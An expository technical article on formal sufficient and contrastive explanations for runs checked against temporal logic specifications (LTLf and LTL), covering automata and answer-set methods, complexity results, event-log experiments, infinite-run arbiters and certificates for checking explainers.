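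The preprint's example is a system with a battery. It has three propositions, "req" (a request arrives), "low" and "charge", and whenever the battery is low, charging must follow. If "follow" means "at the very next step", the rule is

always (low → next charge).

The run that breaks the rule has two steps. At step 0 there is only a request, and at step 1 there is a request and the battery is low. "Next charge" is always false at the last step, so a low battery there breaks the rule.

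Deletion starts with all six events held fixed. It can free both request events, as well as "not low at step 0" and "no charge at step 0", because the battery is still low at the end. Freeing "low at step 1" would allow a run in which the battery is never low, which meets the rule, so this event stays. Deletion can then free "no charge at step 1". The only minimal reason is {low at step 1}.

Now give the run a third step, at which the system charges and nothing else happens. This run meets the rule. Deletion starts with nine events:

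| Event tried | A run that breaks the rule once the event is free | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the three values of "req" | none | drop all three |
| no charge at step 0 | none | drop |
| not low at step 0 | low at 0, no charge at 1 | keep |
| low at step 1 | none | drop |
| no charge at step 1 | none | drop |
| not low at step 2 | low at 2, where the run ends | keep |
| charge at step 2 | low at 1, no charge at 2 | keep |

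One event was enough to guarantee the breach, but guaranteeing compliance takes three because the proof has to cover every step, as it did for the robot in the shop. The reason omits the low battery at step 1, even though it made charging compulsory, because charging at step 2 satisfies the rule whether or not the battery was low before. Anyone who reads the reason as an account of the run will therefore miss the main event.

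The reasons also depend on how exactly someone wrote the rule down. If charging may happen at the same step or any later one, the formula is "always (low → eventually charge)", and both reasons change:

| Charging must come | Why the short run breaks the rule | Why the long run meets it |
|---|---|---|
| at the next step | low at 1 | not low at 0, charge at 2, not low at 2 |
| now or later | low at 1, no charge at 1 | charge at 2 |

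### The smallest change that reverses the verdict

Contrastive sets for a run also consist of events. Since each event has only two possible values, flipping every event in a minimal contrastive set changes the verdict, but flipping only some of them doesn't. Under the "now or later" reading, the short run has two such sets. The verdict changes if either the battery isn't low at step 1 or the system charges at step 1.

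The preprint shows that these sets are the same as the "minimal causes" that Meng and Alrajeh defined in 2025, using Joseph Halpern's theory of causality, for runs that violate an LTLf formula. The minimal causes and the minimal reasons are hitting-set duals, so a program can also derive either from the other.

Breaches tend to have short reasons and long repairs. The preprint illustrates this with a run that breaks N separate rules, each of the form "if aᵢ happens, bᵢ must happen at the next step, if there is one". Each broken rule gives one minimal reason with two events, the presence of aᵢ and the absence of bᵢ one step later. A repair must satisfy every rule by removing aᵢ or adding bᵢ, so there are 2ᴺ minimal repairs, each changing N events. With 12 rules, there are 12 minimal reasons and 4,096 minimal repairs.

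### Checking a reason with an automaton

One way to run the consistency test is to turn the requirement into a finite automaton, which reads the run step by step and accepts it if it ends in an accepting state. The battery rule, with charging due at the next step, needs three states:

- In "clear", the system owes no charge. This is the starting state and the only accepting one. A low reading leads to "owing".
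- In "owing", a charge is due at this step. If it comes, the automaton returns to "clear", or stays in "owing" if the battery is low again. If it doesn't come, the automaton moves to "broken".
- "Broken" is permanent.

To test {low at step 1} for the two-step run, the program tracks every state the automaton could be in. The set fixes nothing at step 0, so the automaton could be in "clear" or "owing" after that step. At step 1 the battery is low, which leads from "clear" to "owing" and from "owing" to "owing" or "broken". Neither "owing" nor "broken" is accepting, so every two-step run with a low battery at step 1 breaks the rule.

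*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) uses deletion with this kind of test, holding or freeing one whole symbol of the input word at a time. For a deterministic automaton with m states and an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, finding a minimal reason for a word of length n takes time proportional to at most |Σ| × m × n². By contrast, even one test is hard for a single decision of a neural network.

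The difficult step is building the automaton. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) notes that every formula in its finite-trace logic has a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. But this automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. Its alphabet also grows with the number of propositions, because each symbol specifies which propositions are true at one step, so 20 propositions give about a million symbols.

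### Checking a reason with a solver

The preprint avoids building the automaton and uses answer set programming instead. In this form of logic programming, the user writes rules and constraints, and a solver (here clingo) looks for sets of facts that satisfy them, called answer sets. The program has three parts:

1. The first part guesses a trace by choosing true or false for every proposition at every step.
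2. The second part evaluates the formula on that trace, from its smallest parts upwards. For example, "p until q" holds at a step if q holds there, or if p holds there and "p until q" holds at the next step. The program rejects the trace if the whole formula is false at step 0.
3. The third part has one constraint for each event, which forces the event to keep its actual value. Each constraint has a switch.

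With all the switches on, the only trace left is the actual run. Since that run breaks the formula, the program has no answer set. A set of events is sufficient if turning on only its switches still leaves no answer set. (For a run that meets the formula, the program uses the negated formula.)

The researchers use an algorithm called MARCO to find all the minimal reasons. It picks a combination of switches whose result is still unknown and calls the solver. If there is no answer set, it removes switches until it has a minimal reason, and never again tries a combination that contains this reason. If there is an answer set, it turns on as many more switches as it can without losing all answer sets. The switches that remain off form a minimal contrastive set, and every later combination must include at least one of them. The algorithm prints each result as soon as it finds it and stops when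 no combinations are left. *Enumerating Minimal Unsatisfiable Cores of LTLf formulas* (2024) adapts the same kind of encoding to parts of a formula instead of events in a run, to find requirements that contradict each other.

The preprint also settles how hard the individual questions are in the worst case:

| Question about a set of events | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Can altering them reverse the verdict? | NP-complete |
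| Do they guarantee the verdict? | coNP-complete |
| Are they a minimal reason? | DP-complete |
| Are they a minimal contrastive set? | coNP-complete |

DP problems combine an NP question with a coNP question. To confirm a minimal reason, a program must show that the set has no counterexample and that removing any event from it allows one. A minimal contrastive set is easier to confirm because the program can flip all the events in the set and check the single resulting trace. It then only has to show that no smaller change works.

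The hardness proofs use runs with a single step, so the formula's ordinary "and", "or" and "not" are enough to make the questions hard. Fixing the length of the run helps, since deciding whether an LTLf formula has a satisfying trace is PSPACE-complete when the trace can have any length, but only NP-complete when the length is bounded.

### Experiments on event logs

The researchers tested their method on six logs of business processes, because these provide real traces from which a program can learn formulae. Five logs are from the BPI Challenge 2020, a data set that *Enhancing the Accuracy of Predictors of Activity Sequences of Business Processes* (2023) describes as two years of travel expense claims from two university departments. The sixth records the treatment of hospital patients with sepsis. For each log, the researchers learned a set of rules in Declare, a language of rule templates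 that translate into LTLf, and explained the verdict on every distinct trace. They discarded 45 problems with contradictory formulae and limited each of the remaining 3,422 to 10 seconds of processor time.

| Log | Traces | Enumeration finished | Minimal reasons per trace | Events per reason | Events per contrastive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic declarations | 89 | 91% | 21 | 4 | 14 |
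| International declarations | 733 | 25% | 83 | 6 | 14 |
| Travel permits | 1,478 | 21% | 177 | 6 | 20 |
| Prepaid costs | 198 | 91% | 43 | 4 | 18 |
| Payment requests | 80 | 99% | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Sepsis | 844 | 26% | 24 | 6 | 12 |

The last three columns are medians for the 31 per cent of traces where the program found every explanation in time. The other traces are probably harder, and some of their reasons had more than 50 events.

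The program found a single reason in 0.09 seconds on average and a first contrastive set in about one second. In 155 cases it found no contrastive set within the time limit because it was still processing a large number of minimal reasons.

The preprint gives no trace lengths for these logs. *A Novel Approach to Process Discovery with Enhanced Loop Handling* (2024) reports that traces in the sepsis log have 3 to 185 steps, with an average of 14, and that the log has 16 different activities. If the learned rules mention all 16, a trace of average length has 224 events (14 × 16), so a reason with six events leaves out nearly all of the record. However, a user who receives one reason for a travel permit sees only one of perhaps 177. The table also combines traces that met the learned rules with traces that broke them, although the battery example suggests that their reasons can look very different.

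The researchers compared the new method with caupybara, Meng and Alrajeh's tool, on the N rules described above. Caupybara tries all sets of one event, then all sets of two, and so on. With four rules, the run has 40 events, and caupybara must rule out about 11,000 sets before it reaches one of the right size. With five rules, there are 60 events and more than 500,000 such sets, and caupybara could no longer find even one repair in 10 seconds. The new method found all the repairs for up to 12 rules.

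Checking a rule on a recorded run is much easier than explaining the result, because checking evaluates only one trace. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) reports checking single Declare rules on synthetic logs of 1,000 traces, each with up to 1,000 steps. A controller that records ten steps per second produces a 1,000-step trace in under two minutes, but explaining the result for that trace would mean searching through a thousand events for each proposition.

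Much longer records can be explained when an automaton already exists. Cuartas Granada and colleagues tested benchmarks that included an automaton with 30,590 states that recognises malicious network traffic, and inputs of up to 2,557 symbols. They allowed 10 minutes per input. Across all benchmarks, the inputs for which they found every explanation within that limit took about 20 seconds on average.

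### Which runs the guarantee covers

In the definition used so far, every proposition may take either value at every step, so the guarantee covers all traces of the run's length. There are 64 such traces for the two-step battery run and 512 for the three-step run. Many of them may be impossible for the system that produced the run. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe instead require the guarantee to hold only for the traces of a given system.

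Suppose the battery is low exactly when a request arrives for the second step in a row, and the controller charges exactly one step after every low reading. Both example runs are possible in this system. The requests now determine everything else, so there are only four possible runs of two steps and eight of three. The minimal reasons change (with charging due at the next step):

| Run | Over all traces of that length | Over the system's traces |
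|---|---|---|
| two steps, breaks the rule | {low at 1} | {low at 1} or {req at 0, req at 1} |
| three steps, meets the rule | {not low at 0, charge at 2, not low at 2} | {not low at 2} or {no req at 2} |

A reason that covers all traces also covers the system's traces, but it may no longer be minimal. Narrowing the range to the system's traces connects requests to the battery, which shows a user who can space out requests how to avoid the breach. It also removes "charge at 2" from the second reason, because the controller's rule guarantees it. The wider range of all traces is therefore more useful to someone who wants evidence that the controller charges when it should.

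Considering only traces the system can produce doesn't require a new algorithm if an LTLf formula can describe the system. For a run that breaks φ, the user can ask why it breaks "φ and the system's rules". The run obeys the system's rules, so it can break this combination only by breaking φ. The solver will then accept only traces that obey those rules as counterexamples.

A weaker restriction, common in work on business processes, is to assume that exactly one activity happens at each step, as *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* does. With 16 activities, this leaves 4,096 possible traces of three steps instead of about 280 trillion. It can also shorten reasons, since one activity's presence at a step rules out the other fifteen.

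The length of the run is fixed too, but it never appears in the reason. "Low at step 1" guarantees a breach in every run of two steps, but the three-step run contains the same event and meets the rule. Cuartas Granada and colleagues give a similar example, in which a path of 13 moves, which a planner might have produced, fails to reach the exit of a maze. One minimal reason is that the last move is to the right, because no path of 13 moves that ends this way succeeds. The path has eight minimal reasons, and five of them include move 11. That move goes up, which is a mistake with only two moves left but might be harmless on a longer path. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also define reasons that allow a freed symbol to become a string of any length. These reasons must hold over more words, so they may have to include more symbols.

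### What a recorded run shows about the program

To apply the method to a planner or controller, the user needs only a requirement and a record of which propositions were true at each step. The method never runs the planner or controller, so the decisions can come from a neural network, a search algorithm or a human operator. If nobody has carried out the plan yet, the planner's model can supply the predicted states.

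The controller in the example charges after every low reading, but its two-step run breaks the rule, only because the recording stopped before the controller could charge. The reason {low at step 1} is correct about the record, but it is not evidence of a fault in the controller.

A reason can also consist of the program's own actions. "Charge at step 2" helps explain why the run met the rule, but not why the controller charged. The user needs a sufficient reason for the action to explain that, which requires access to the policy.

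A run that meets its requirement may still show little about the program. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives an example from FrozenLake, a small test environment where an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The specification includes the clause "if act ever happens, reset must eventually follow". Two paths both reach the goal in eight moves. One passes through a square labelled "act" and later one labelled "reset". The other never visits "act", so it satisfies the clause without having to reset.

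Sufficient reasons can show this difference. If the second path doesn't visit "reset" either, the only minimal reason for meeting the clause is that "act" is false at all nine recorded positions. For the first path, the reason includes the reset and the absence of "act" after it. When a reason consists entirely of absent triggers, the user can see that the run never tested the clause.

A sufficient reason for the run doesn't explain why the policy avoided "act". Bacchiani points out that an environment can make a clause irrelevant whatever the policy does, that a policy can happen to settle on one of several equally good paths, and that the ordinary task reward may already produce the same behaviour without the clause. The recorded run, and therefore its sufficient reasons, can be identical in all three cases. In FrozenLake, the first path rules out the environment as the explanation, but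 finding that path requires looking beyond the run the policy produced.

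## What changes when a controller runs without end?

The two-step battery run broke its rule only because the recording stopped before the controller could charge. Many controllers have no planned last step, so computer scientists usually evaluate them on infinite runs, using LTL instead of its finite-run version, LTLf. A finite run has finitely many events, so a program that keeps removing unneeded ones will eventually find a minimal reason. On an infinite run, the program may never finish, and sometimes no minimal reason exists.

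Ferrère, Maler and Ničković studied sufficient sets of events on infinite traces in 2015. According to *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, their algorithm returns a single set that may not be minimal. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe look for minimal reasons and require the guarantee to hold only for the runs of a given controller.

### The biased arbiter

The running example is an arbiter, a controller that gives two users access to a shared resource. At each step, each user may request access, and the arbiter answers within the same step. It grants every request by user 1, but grants user 2's requests only if user 1 has never made one. If both make their first request at the same step, user 1 gets access and user 2 never will.

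Like every controller in their model, the arbiter is input-deterministic, meaning that the inputs settle the entire run.

Let T be the controller, π one of its runs, and φ an LTL formula that π meets. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe call φ the effect. (To explain why a run breaks a specification, the user takes the negated specification as the effect.) Let R be a set of input events, which may be infinite. R is a sufficient reason for the effect if

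for every run τ of T: if τ agrees with π on R, then τ meets φ.

A reason can mention only input events, even when the effect mentions outputs, so it never explains the controller's behaviour by the controller's own actions, unlike "charge at step 2" in the battery example. As with single decisions, the set of all input events is always sufficient.

Suppose both users request access at every step. User 2 never gets it, and the single event "user 1 requests at step 0" is a sufficient reason for that. It is the only minimal one, because if this event were not fixed, user 1 could stay silent at step 0, and user 2, who requests access at that step, would get it.

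Now suppose neither user ever makes a request. User 2 never gets access in this run either, but the only minimal reason is infinite. It consists of user 2 making no request at step 0, at step 1, and so on forever. If we leave out step 500, user 2 could request access then and would get it, because user 1 still hasn't made a request.

### When a reason can always shrink

When a controller runs without end, an effect may have no minimal sufficient reason. For example, if user 1 requests access at every step, the effect to explain might be "user 1 gets access infinitely often". Any infinite set of user 1's requests guarantees this effect, but a finite set doesn't, because user 1 could stop asking after the last request in it. Removing one request from an infinite set leaves a set that is still infinite and therefore still sufficient, so every sufficient reason contains a smaller one. A tool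 could report only every hundredth request, but a sparser reason would always be available.

The deletion algorithm would fail here even if it could go through all the events in order of time. It would drop user 1's request at step 0 because infinitely many requests remain, and it would drop the request at every later step for the same reason. The set is still sufficient after each deletion, but in the end nothing is left, and the empty set is not sufficient because user 1 might never ask.

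This cannot happen with an effect that a finite part of a run can refute, such as "user 2 never gets access". If a run breaks such an effect at step n, then so does a second run with the same inputs up to step n and π's inputs afterwards. The second run differs from π in only finitely many events. If deletion had dropped all of these events, it would have dropped the last of them after finitely many tests, but at that test the solver would have found the second run as a counterexample and kept the event. So the set that remains in the limit is sufficient, and it is minimal because every event in it has a counterexample.

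An effect also has a minimal reason if a finite part of the run is enough to confirm it. If user 1 gets access at step n, the inputs up to step n are a finite sufficient reason for "user 1 eventually gets access". Deletion should start from these inputs, not the infinite set. If user 1 asks at every step, any single request is a minimal reason for this effect, but deleting from the infinite set in order of time would again remove every request.

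"Infinitely often" belongs to neither group. However long we watch, user 1 may still stop asking or start again.

### Writing an infinite reason down

A program can return an infinite set only if the set has a finite description. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe use ultimately periodic sets, which consist of an arbitrary finite beginning followed by a pattern that repeats forever. One example is "User 2 makes no request" at every step. Their prototype prints such a reason as a short table, with the beginning above a line and the repeating steps below it. They also assume the run π is ultimately periodic.

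They search for these sets using HyperLTL, because an LTL formula describes one trace and the definition of a sufficient reason compares many. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which puts "for all traces" and "there is a trace" in front of an LTL formula and labels each proposition with the trace it belongs to.

The quantifiers range over traces, so the set R has to become a trace as well. At each step, this trace lists the inputs that R holds fixed at that step, and an extra marker distinguishes it from a real run. One additional state in the controller is enough to produce every such trace. The sufficiency of R then becomes

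for all runs π′: if □ ⋀ₐ (a_R → (a_π ↔ a_π′)), then π′ meets φ.

Here □ means "always", and the large ∧ covers every input a. When a_R is true at some step, a must have the same value in π′ as in π at that step, whether true or false.

For minimality, the formula adds that no proper subset of R is sufficient. To find a minimal reason, the program puts "there is a trace R" in front of the formula and gives it to a model checker, which decides whether a system satisfies a formula. If the answer is yes, the model checker returns R.

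This also proves that if a run has any minimal reason, it has an ultimately periodic one. The model checker searches for R with a finite-state automaton. An infinite path through it must return to some state again and again, so the model checker can take the stretch between two suitable visits and repeat it forever.

The theorem does not imply that every minimal reason is periodic. Suppose again that user 1 asks at every step, and consider the effect "user 1 never goes two steps in a row without access". A set of requests is sufficient if it never skips two steps in a row, and minimal if each request in it is also next to a skipped step. The requests at steps 0, 2, 4, … form one such set, and those at steps 0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, … form another. There can be either one request or two between each skipped step and the next, so there are uncountably many minimal reasons, and most of them never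 become periodic. MARCO could list every minimal reason for a finite run, but no program can do so for this infinite one.

Even when every minimal reason is finite, there may be no limit to their size. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe give a run in which user 1 makes two requests with one request by user 2 between them, then two with two between them, then two with three, and so on. The effect is that at some point user 1 makes a request and user 2 then asks at every step until user 1 asks again. Each of these stretches is a minimal reason, and they contain three, four, five and more events. (This run never repeats, so it illustrates the definition but is not a valid input for their algorithm.)

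### Reasons that are properties

A set of events can only specify particular inputs at particular steps, so it cannot express "user 1 requests infinitely often" without choosing which requests. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore define a temporal sufficient reason as a property of the input sequence. A property P is a temporal sufficient reason for φ on a run π if π has P and every run of the controller that has P satisfies φ.

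Both conditions are necessary. A property that no run has, such as "user 1 both requests and doesn't request at step 0", would satisfy the second condition for any effect. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe give the model checker a formula that covers only the second condition, so a tool must also check that π has the property. This is easy for a periodic run.

When user 1 requests at every step, "user 1 eventually gets access" has many temporal reasons, including:

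- user 1 always requests;
- user 1 requests infinitely often;
- user 1 requests at step 0;
- user 1 eventually requests.

The last property is the weakest, because every input sequence that has one of the others also has it. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe call the weakest temporal reason "minimal", even though it covers the most input sequences. This is consistent with calling a small set of events minimal, since a small set also covers more sequences than a large one.

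There is always exactly one weakest temporal reason. If P and Q are both temporal reasons, then "P or Q" is also one, and it is at least as weak as either. Sets of events can't be combined with "or" in this way, which is why the braking car had two minimal reasons, {obstacle} and {wet, fast}. The single property "obstacle, or wet and fast" covers both.

The program builds the weakest reason in three steps:

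1. It translates the effect into a Büchi automaton, which reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if some path passes through accepting states infinitely often. For "user 1 gets access infinitely often", two states are enough. The automaton enters the accepting state whenever user 1 gets access and the other state whenever user 1 doesn't.
2. It runs this automaton side by side with the controller. The combined automaton accepts exactly those runs of the controller that have the effect.
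3. It erases the outputs from the labels, leaving an automaton that reads only inputs. The arbiter grants every request by user 1, so the result accepts exactly the input sequences in which user 1 requests infinitely often.

The proof that this property is the weakest depends on the controller being deterministic, which means each input sequence produces exactly one run. If a property allowed a sequence that the final automaton rejects, the run for that sequence would violate the effect, so the property would not be a sufficient reason.

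An event-based reason for this effect could always be made smaller, but the temporal reason is "user 1 requests infinitely often". Here the effect and the reason are both LTL formulae, but another example from the paper shows that this isn't always possible. A controller has one input, i, one output, o, and two internal states. In the first state, if i is true, it outputs o and moves to the second state. If i is false, it doesn't output o and stays in the first state. In the second state, it outputs o whatever the input is and returns to the first.

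Suppose i is true at every step, so the controller always outputs o. One temporal reason is "i is always true". A weaker one is "i is true at step 0 and at every step from 2 on". The weakest is "i is true at every even step", because the controller ignores its input at odd steps.

No LTL formula expresses this property, a result that *A Short Note on Infinite Union/Intersection of Omega Regular Languages* (2016) credits to Pierre Wolper (1983). LTL can describe strict alternation, in which i is true at even steps and false at odd ones, because each value determines the next. But if i may take either value at odd steps, the sequence no longer shows whether a step is odd or even, and LTL has no operator that keeps count. A Büchi automaton can track whether a step is odd or even with two states. The effect "always o" is a simple LTL formula, so the difficulty comes from the controller's memory.

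### What the weakest reason explains about a run

The construction uses the controller and the effect but never the run. The run only has to meet the effect, as Frenkel and Rutman Moshe point out, and all runs that do have the same weakest reason. For the arbiter and "user 2 never gets access", that reason is "user 2 makes no request before user 1's first". Here it is next to the event-based reasons for three runs:

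| Run | The only minimal set of events | Weakest temporal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both users request at every step | user 1 requests at step 0 | user 2 makes no request before user 1's first |
| Nobody ever requests | user 2 makes no request at step 0, 1, 2, … | the same |
| User 1 requests only at step 2, user 2 at every step from 3 on | user 2 makes no request at steps 0 and 1, user 1 requests at step 2 | the same |

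In the first run, user 1 shut user 2 out immediately, while in the second, user 2 never made a request. Someone asking why user 2 got nothing on a particular day would want to know which of these happened, but the weakest temporal reason does not distinguish between them.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation local if it depends on the case at hand and global if it doesn't. By that definition, the weakest temporal reason is global. It describes the controller, just as the rule "obstacle, or wet and fast" describes when the car brakes. It is still useful to an engineer who wants user 2 to get access, because it shows that user 2 must ask before user 1 ever does and that no later change in the inputs will help.

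We still have to explain why the run's inputs have the weakest property. An input sequence has this property if and only if the controller's run on it has the effect, so the input events that guarantee the property are exactly the event-based reasons we started with. The weakest reason therefore replaces a question about the controller with an equivalent one about its inputs, which is still unanswered.

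Stronger temporal reasons do depend on the run. "User 1 requests at step 0" is a temporal reason for the first run in the table but not for the other two, where user 1 doesn't request at step 0. However, the definition has no rule for choosing among them. "Both users request at every step" also guarantees the effect, but it repeats the entire record.

Work on temporal causality explains an effect in a particular run. In *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024) compute the cause, also as an automaton, by comparing that run with others using a similarity measure. *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* (2025) gives the example of a run in which a failure occurs after two successive requests, and the task is to find which request caused it. The weakest temporal reason would cover every pattern of requests that leads to the failure, including patterns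 unrelated to this run.

### How hard the questions are

The cost depends mainly on how often a HyperLTL formula switches between "for all traces" and "there is a trace". *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) puts the price of each switch at a further exponential. The proofs of Frenkel and Rutman Moshe establish the following:

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Check that a set of events is sufficient | PSPACE-complete |
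| Check that a set of events is a minimal reason | PSPACE-hard, at most double-exponential |
| Find a minimal set of events | at most triple-exponential time in the size of the effect |
| Check a temporal reason | PSPACE-complete |
| Find the weakest temporal reason | exponential in the size of the effect |
| Check a minimal contrastive explanation | PSPACE-complete |
| Find a minimal contrastive explanation | at most double-exponential |

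PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Checking sufficiency is in PSPACE because writing π and R into the problem leaves a single "for all runs", which ordinary LTL model checking handles. Checking sufficiency is also at least as hard as model checking, because the empty set is sufficient exactly when every run of the controller has the effect.

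Minimality introduces a switch from "for every" to "there is", because for every smaller set there must be a run that agrees with π on that set and breaks the effect. Finding a minimal reason puts "there is a set" in front of this, which adds a second switch. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe call the complexity of finding one "double-exponential" in their proof but state the theorem with a triple-exponential bound. The two are consistent if the first refers to memory and the second to time, since a program with double-exponential memory can run for triple-exponential time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* does measure the complexity in memory.

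According to the preprint's introduction, verifying reasons is PSPACE-complete for all the variants, including minimal ones. For minimal sets of events, however, the body proves only that the problem is PSPACE-hard and gives the much higher upper bound in the table.

The claim still holds for finite sets. As on finite runs, the program needs one sufficiency test for the set and one for each event, and each test takes polynomial memory.

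An infinite set would need infinitely many tests. Testing each event in its repeating pattern once isn't enough, because the controller may be in a different state by the thousandth repetition, and removing an event then may have a different result from removing it in the first repetition. The automata have finitely many states, so the tests must eventually start to repeat, but the preprint does not show that polynomial memory is enough to reach that point.

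The introduction's claim is more accurate when the reasons are temporal. To check that a property is the weakest reason, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe compare it with the automaton they construct. They give no bound for this comparison, but polynomial memory is enough. Building an automaton that accepts everything another automaton rejects generally takes a lot of computation. Here, the rejected input sequences are exactly those on which the controller violates the effect, so the program can run the same construction on the negated effect. The causality method has no such shortcut. Its algorithm complements Büchi automata twice, which *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* identifies as the main source of its blow-up.

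Another proof in the preprint has a gap. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe define the set of all minimal contrastive explanations for a run and say that checking whether a proposed set is that set is PSPACE-complete. The formula in their proof tests whether every member of the proposed set is a minimal contrastive explanation, but not whether any are missing, so the empty set would always pass.

Worst-case upper bounds may be a poor guide to how hard typical problems are. *AutoHyper* (2023) tests a HyperLTL model checker on random formulae with one to four switches. The running time rose with each switch, but by much less than in the theoretical worst case. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe likewise say that their prototype finds minimal reasons in reasonable time. They tested it on small systems written into the code by hand. Finding a weakest temporal reason took about 12 or 13 milliseconds in each of eleven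 examples, and none of the resulting automata had more than four states.

### Which half of the duality survives

On a finite run, minimal reasons and minimal contrastive sets are hitting-set duals. Ignatiev and colleagues proved this duality for classifiers with finitely many inputs, but Frenkel and Rutman Moshe say that it fails for reactive systems.

Their contrastive explanations are whole runs in which the effect does not occur. The distance between two runs is their difference set, which contains every input event on which they disagree. A contrastive explanation is minimal if no other run without the effect has a difference set from π that lies inside its own. If both users request access at every step of π, the only minimal contrastive explanation for "user 1 eventually gets access" is the run in which user 1 never requests access and user 2 still does at every step, so the difference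 set contains all of user 1's requests.

Duality holds in this example. Each of user 1's requests is a minimal reason by itself, so a set that hits all of these reasons must contain every one of those requests.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe argue that changing every event in one minimal reason may not avoid the effect, because another reason may remain, and that changing every event in every minimal reason is more than necessary, because one event from each is enough. This is an argument against a cruder relation than hitting-set duality, which requires a set with one event from each minimal reason. They prove only that a minimal contrastive explanation changes at least one event in every minimal reason.

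The failure arises because the runs are infinite. It has been attributed to the controller, which affects the outcome in addition to the formula. But the controller is deterministic, so together with the formula it assigns a yes or a no to each input sequence, just as a classifier does. If the runs had a fixed finite length, the theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues would apply with the controller as part of the model.

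The basic relation survives even so, because the argument for it on single decisions doesn't depend on the number of events:

- A set of events is sufficient if and only if it meets the difference set of every run that breaks the effect.
- The minimal reasons are exactly the minimal sets that do this.

The other direction also holds if we consider all sufficient reasons, not just the minimal ones. Suppose a set C contains at least one event from every sufficient reason. The events outside C then can't form a sufficient reason, so some run agrees with π on all of them but avoids the effect. This run differs from π only on events in C, so changing events in C alone can avoid the effect.

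On an infinite run, an effect can have sufficient reasons but no minimal one. Suppose both users request access at every step, and the effect is "user 1 gets access infinitely often, and user 2 does not get access at step 0". Every sufficient reason must contain user 1's request at step 0 and infinitely many of user 1's later requests. Removing any one of those later requests leaves a smaller sufficient reason, so no sufficient reason is minimal. The effect still has exactly one minimal contrastive explanation, in which user 1 makes no request at step 0 but requests access at every later step. Its difference set is {user 1 requests at step 0}.

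The minimal reasons and the minimal difference sets can no longer be recovered from each other. There are no minimal reasons, so the smallest set that hits all of them is the empty set, but changing nothing does not avoid the effect. The smallest set that hits the one minimal difference set is {user 1 requests at step 0}, which is not a sufficient reason because user 1 might never request again. A program that derived reasons from minimal contrastive explanations alone would still return this set as a reason.

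The full duality holds again for effects that a finite piece of a run can refute, such as "user 2 never gets access". If a run breaks such an effect, we can replace its inputs after the first violation with π's. The new run still breaks the effect, and its difference set is finite, so it must contain a minimal one. Deletion also finds a minimal reason inside any sufficient set. The duality therefore needs only the minimal difference sets and the minimal reasons. It also holds in full for effects that a finite piece of a run can confirm, because every sufficient set for them contains a finite one. For other effects, such as something happening infinitely often, a tool has to use the difference sets of all the runs that break the effect, or give a temporal reason instead.

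## Can an explanation be checked without trusting the tool that produced it?

An explainer can give a wrong answer even when its definitions are sound. For example, the backward method for neural controllers can return a set that is not sufficient, because its pseudocode takes a shortcut. A further consistency test would expose the mistake, but it relies on a solver, and solvers have bugs too. Marques-Silva (2026) argues in *Trustable Explainable AI* that formal guarantees matter only if people can check the explainers themselves for bugs.

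There are two ways to do this. The tool can deliver a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that a separate, simpler program can check. Alternatively, its developers can prove in advance that the tool always answers correctly.

### A certificate for {wet, fast}

Calling a set a minimal sufficient reason means claiming that it is sufficient for the decision and that every element is needed. Sufficiency means that every possible case that agrees with the actual one on those elements gets the same decision, so it needs a proof. To show that an element is needed, one counterexample is enough, which is a case that agrees with the actual one on all the other elements of the reason but gets a different decision. Smaller subsets don't need their own counterexamples, because adding elements to a sufficient reason leaves it sufficient.

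Here is the full certificate for {wet, fast} when all three inputs of the braking controller are true:

| Claim | Evidence | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes in the actual case | obstacle, wet, fast | runs the controller |
| {wet, fast} is sufficient | "if wet and fast, then brake" contradicts "wet, fast, not braking" | follows the one step of the proof |
| "wet" cannot go | no obstacle, dry, fast | runs the controller, which does not brake |
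| "fast" cannot go | no obstacle, wet, slow | runs the controller, which does not brake |

Checking a reason with k elements requires one proof and k counterexamples. The deletion algorithm has produced all of them by the time it stops. It found a counterexample for each input it kept. The proof comes from the last test that found no counterexample, because that test was run on the set the algorithm returns. The tool can therefore discard the proofs from earlier tests.

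The counterexamples are easy to check. For a picture with a minimal reason of 300 pixels, the checker runs the network on 300 altered pictures. The proof that the set is sufficient can be very long. Deciding whether a set is sufficient for a neural network is coNP-complete, so if every sufficient set had a short proof that was quick to check, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe.

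A minimum reason also needs evidence that no smaller set is sufficient. Suppose a controller acts when at least two of its three sensors a, b and c are true, and all three are true. Switching off any two sensors changes the decision, so every sufficient reason contains at least one sensor from each pair. Let a = 1 mean that sensor a is in the reason, and likewise for b and c. The three cases then give

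a + b ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1.

Adding these gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3, so a + b + c is at least 1.5. The sum is a whole number, so it is at least 2, and therefore a reason with two sensors is a minimum reason.

### What can serve as the proof

SAT solvers, which handle true-or-false constraints, can write a log of their reasoning. Each line adds a clause, which is a list of statements joined by "or". To check a line, the checker treats the new clause as false and looks for older clauses with only one statement that can still be true. These clauses force further values until two values contradict each other.

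Fixing {wet, fast} leads to a contradiction immediately. In a slightly harder case, fixing the reason leaves four clauses: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". None of them forces a value for x or y yet. The log's first line is "x". The checker accepts it because if x were false, the first clause would force y to be true and the second would force it to be false. With x true, the other two clauses contradict each other in the same way, so no counterexample exists. DRAT is a widely used format for such logs, and its checkers are much simpler than the solvers.

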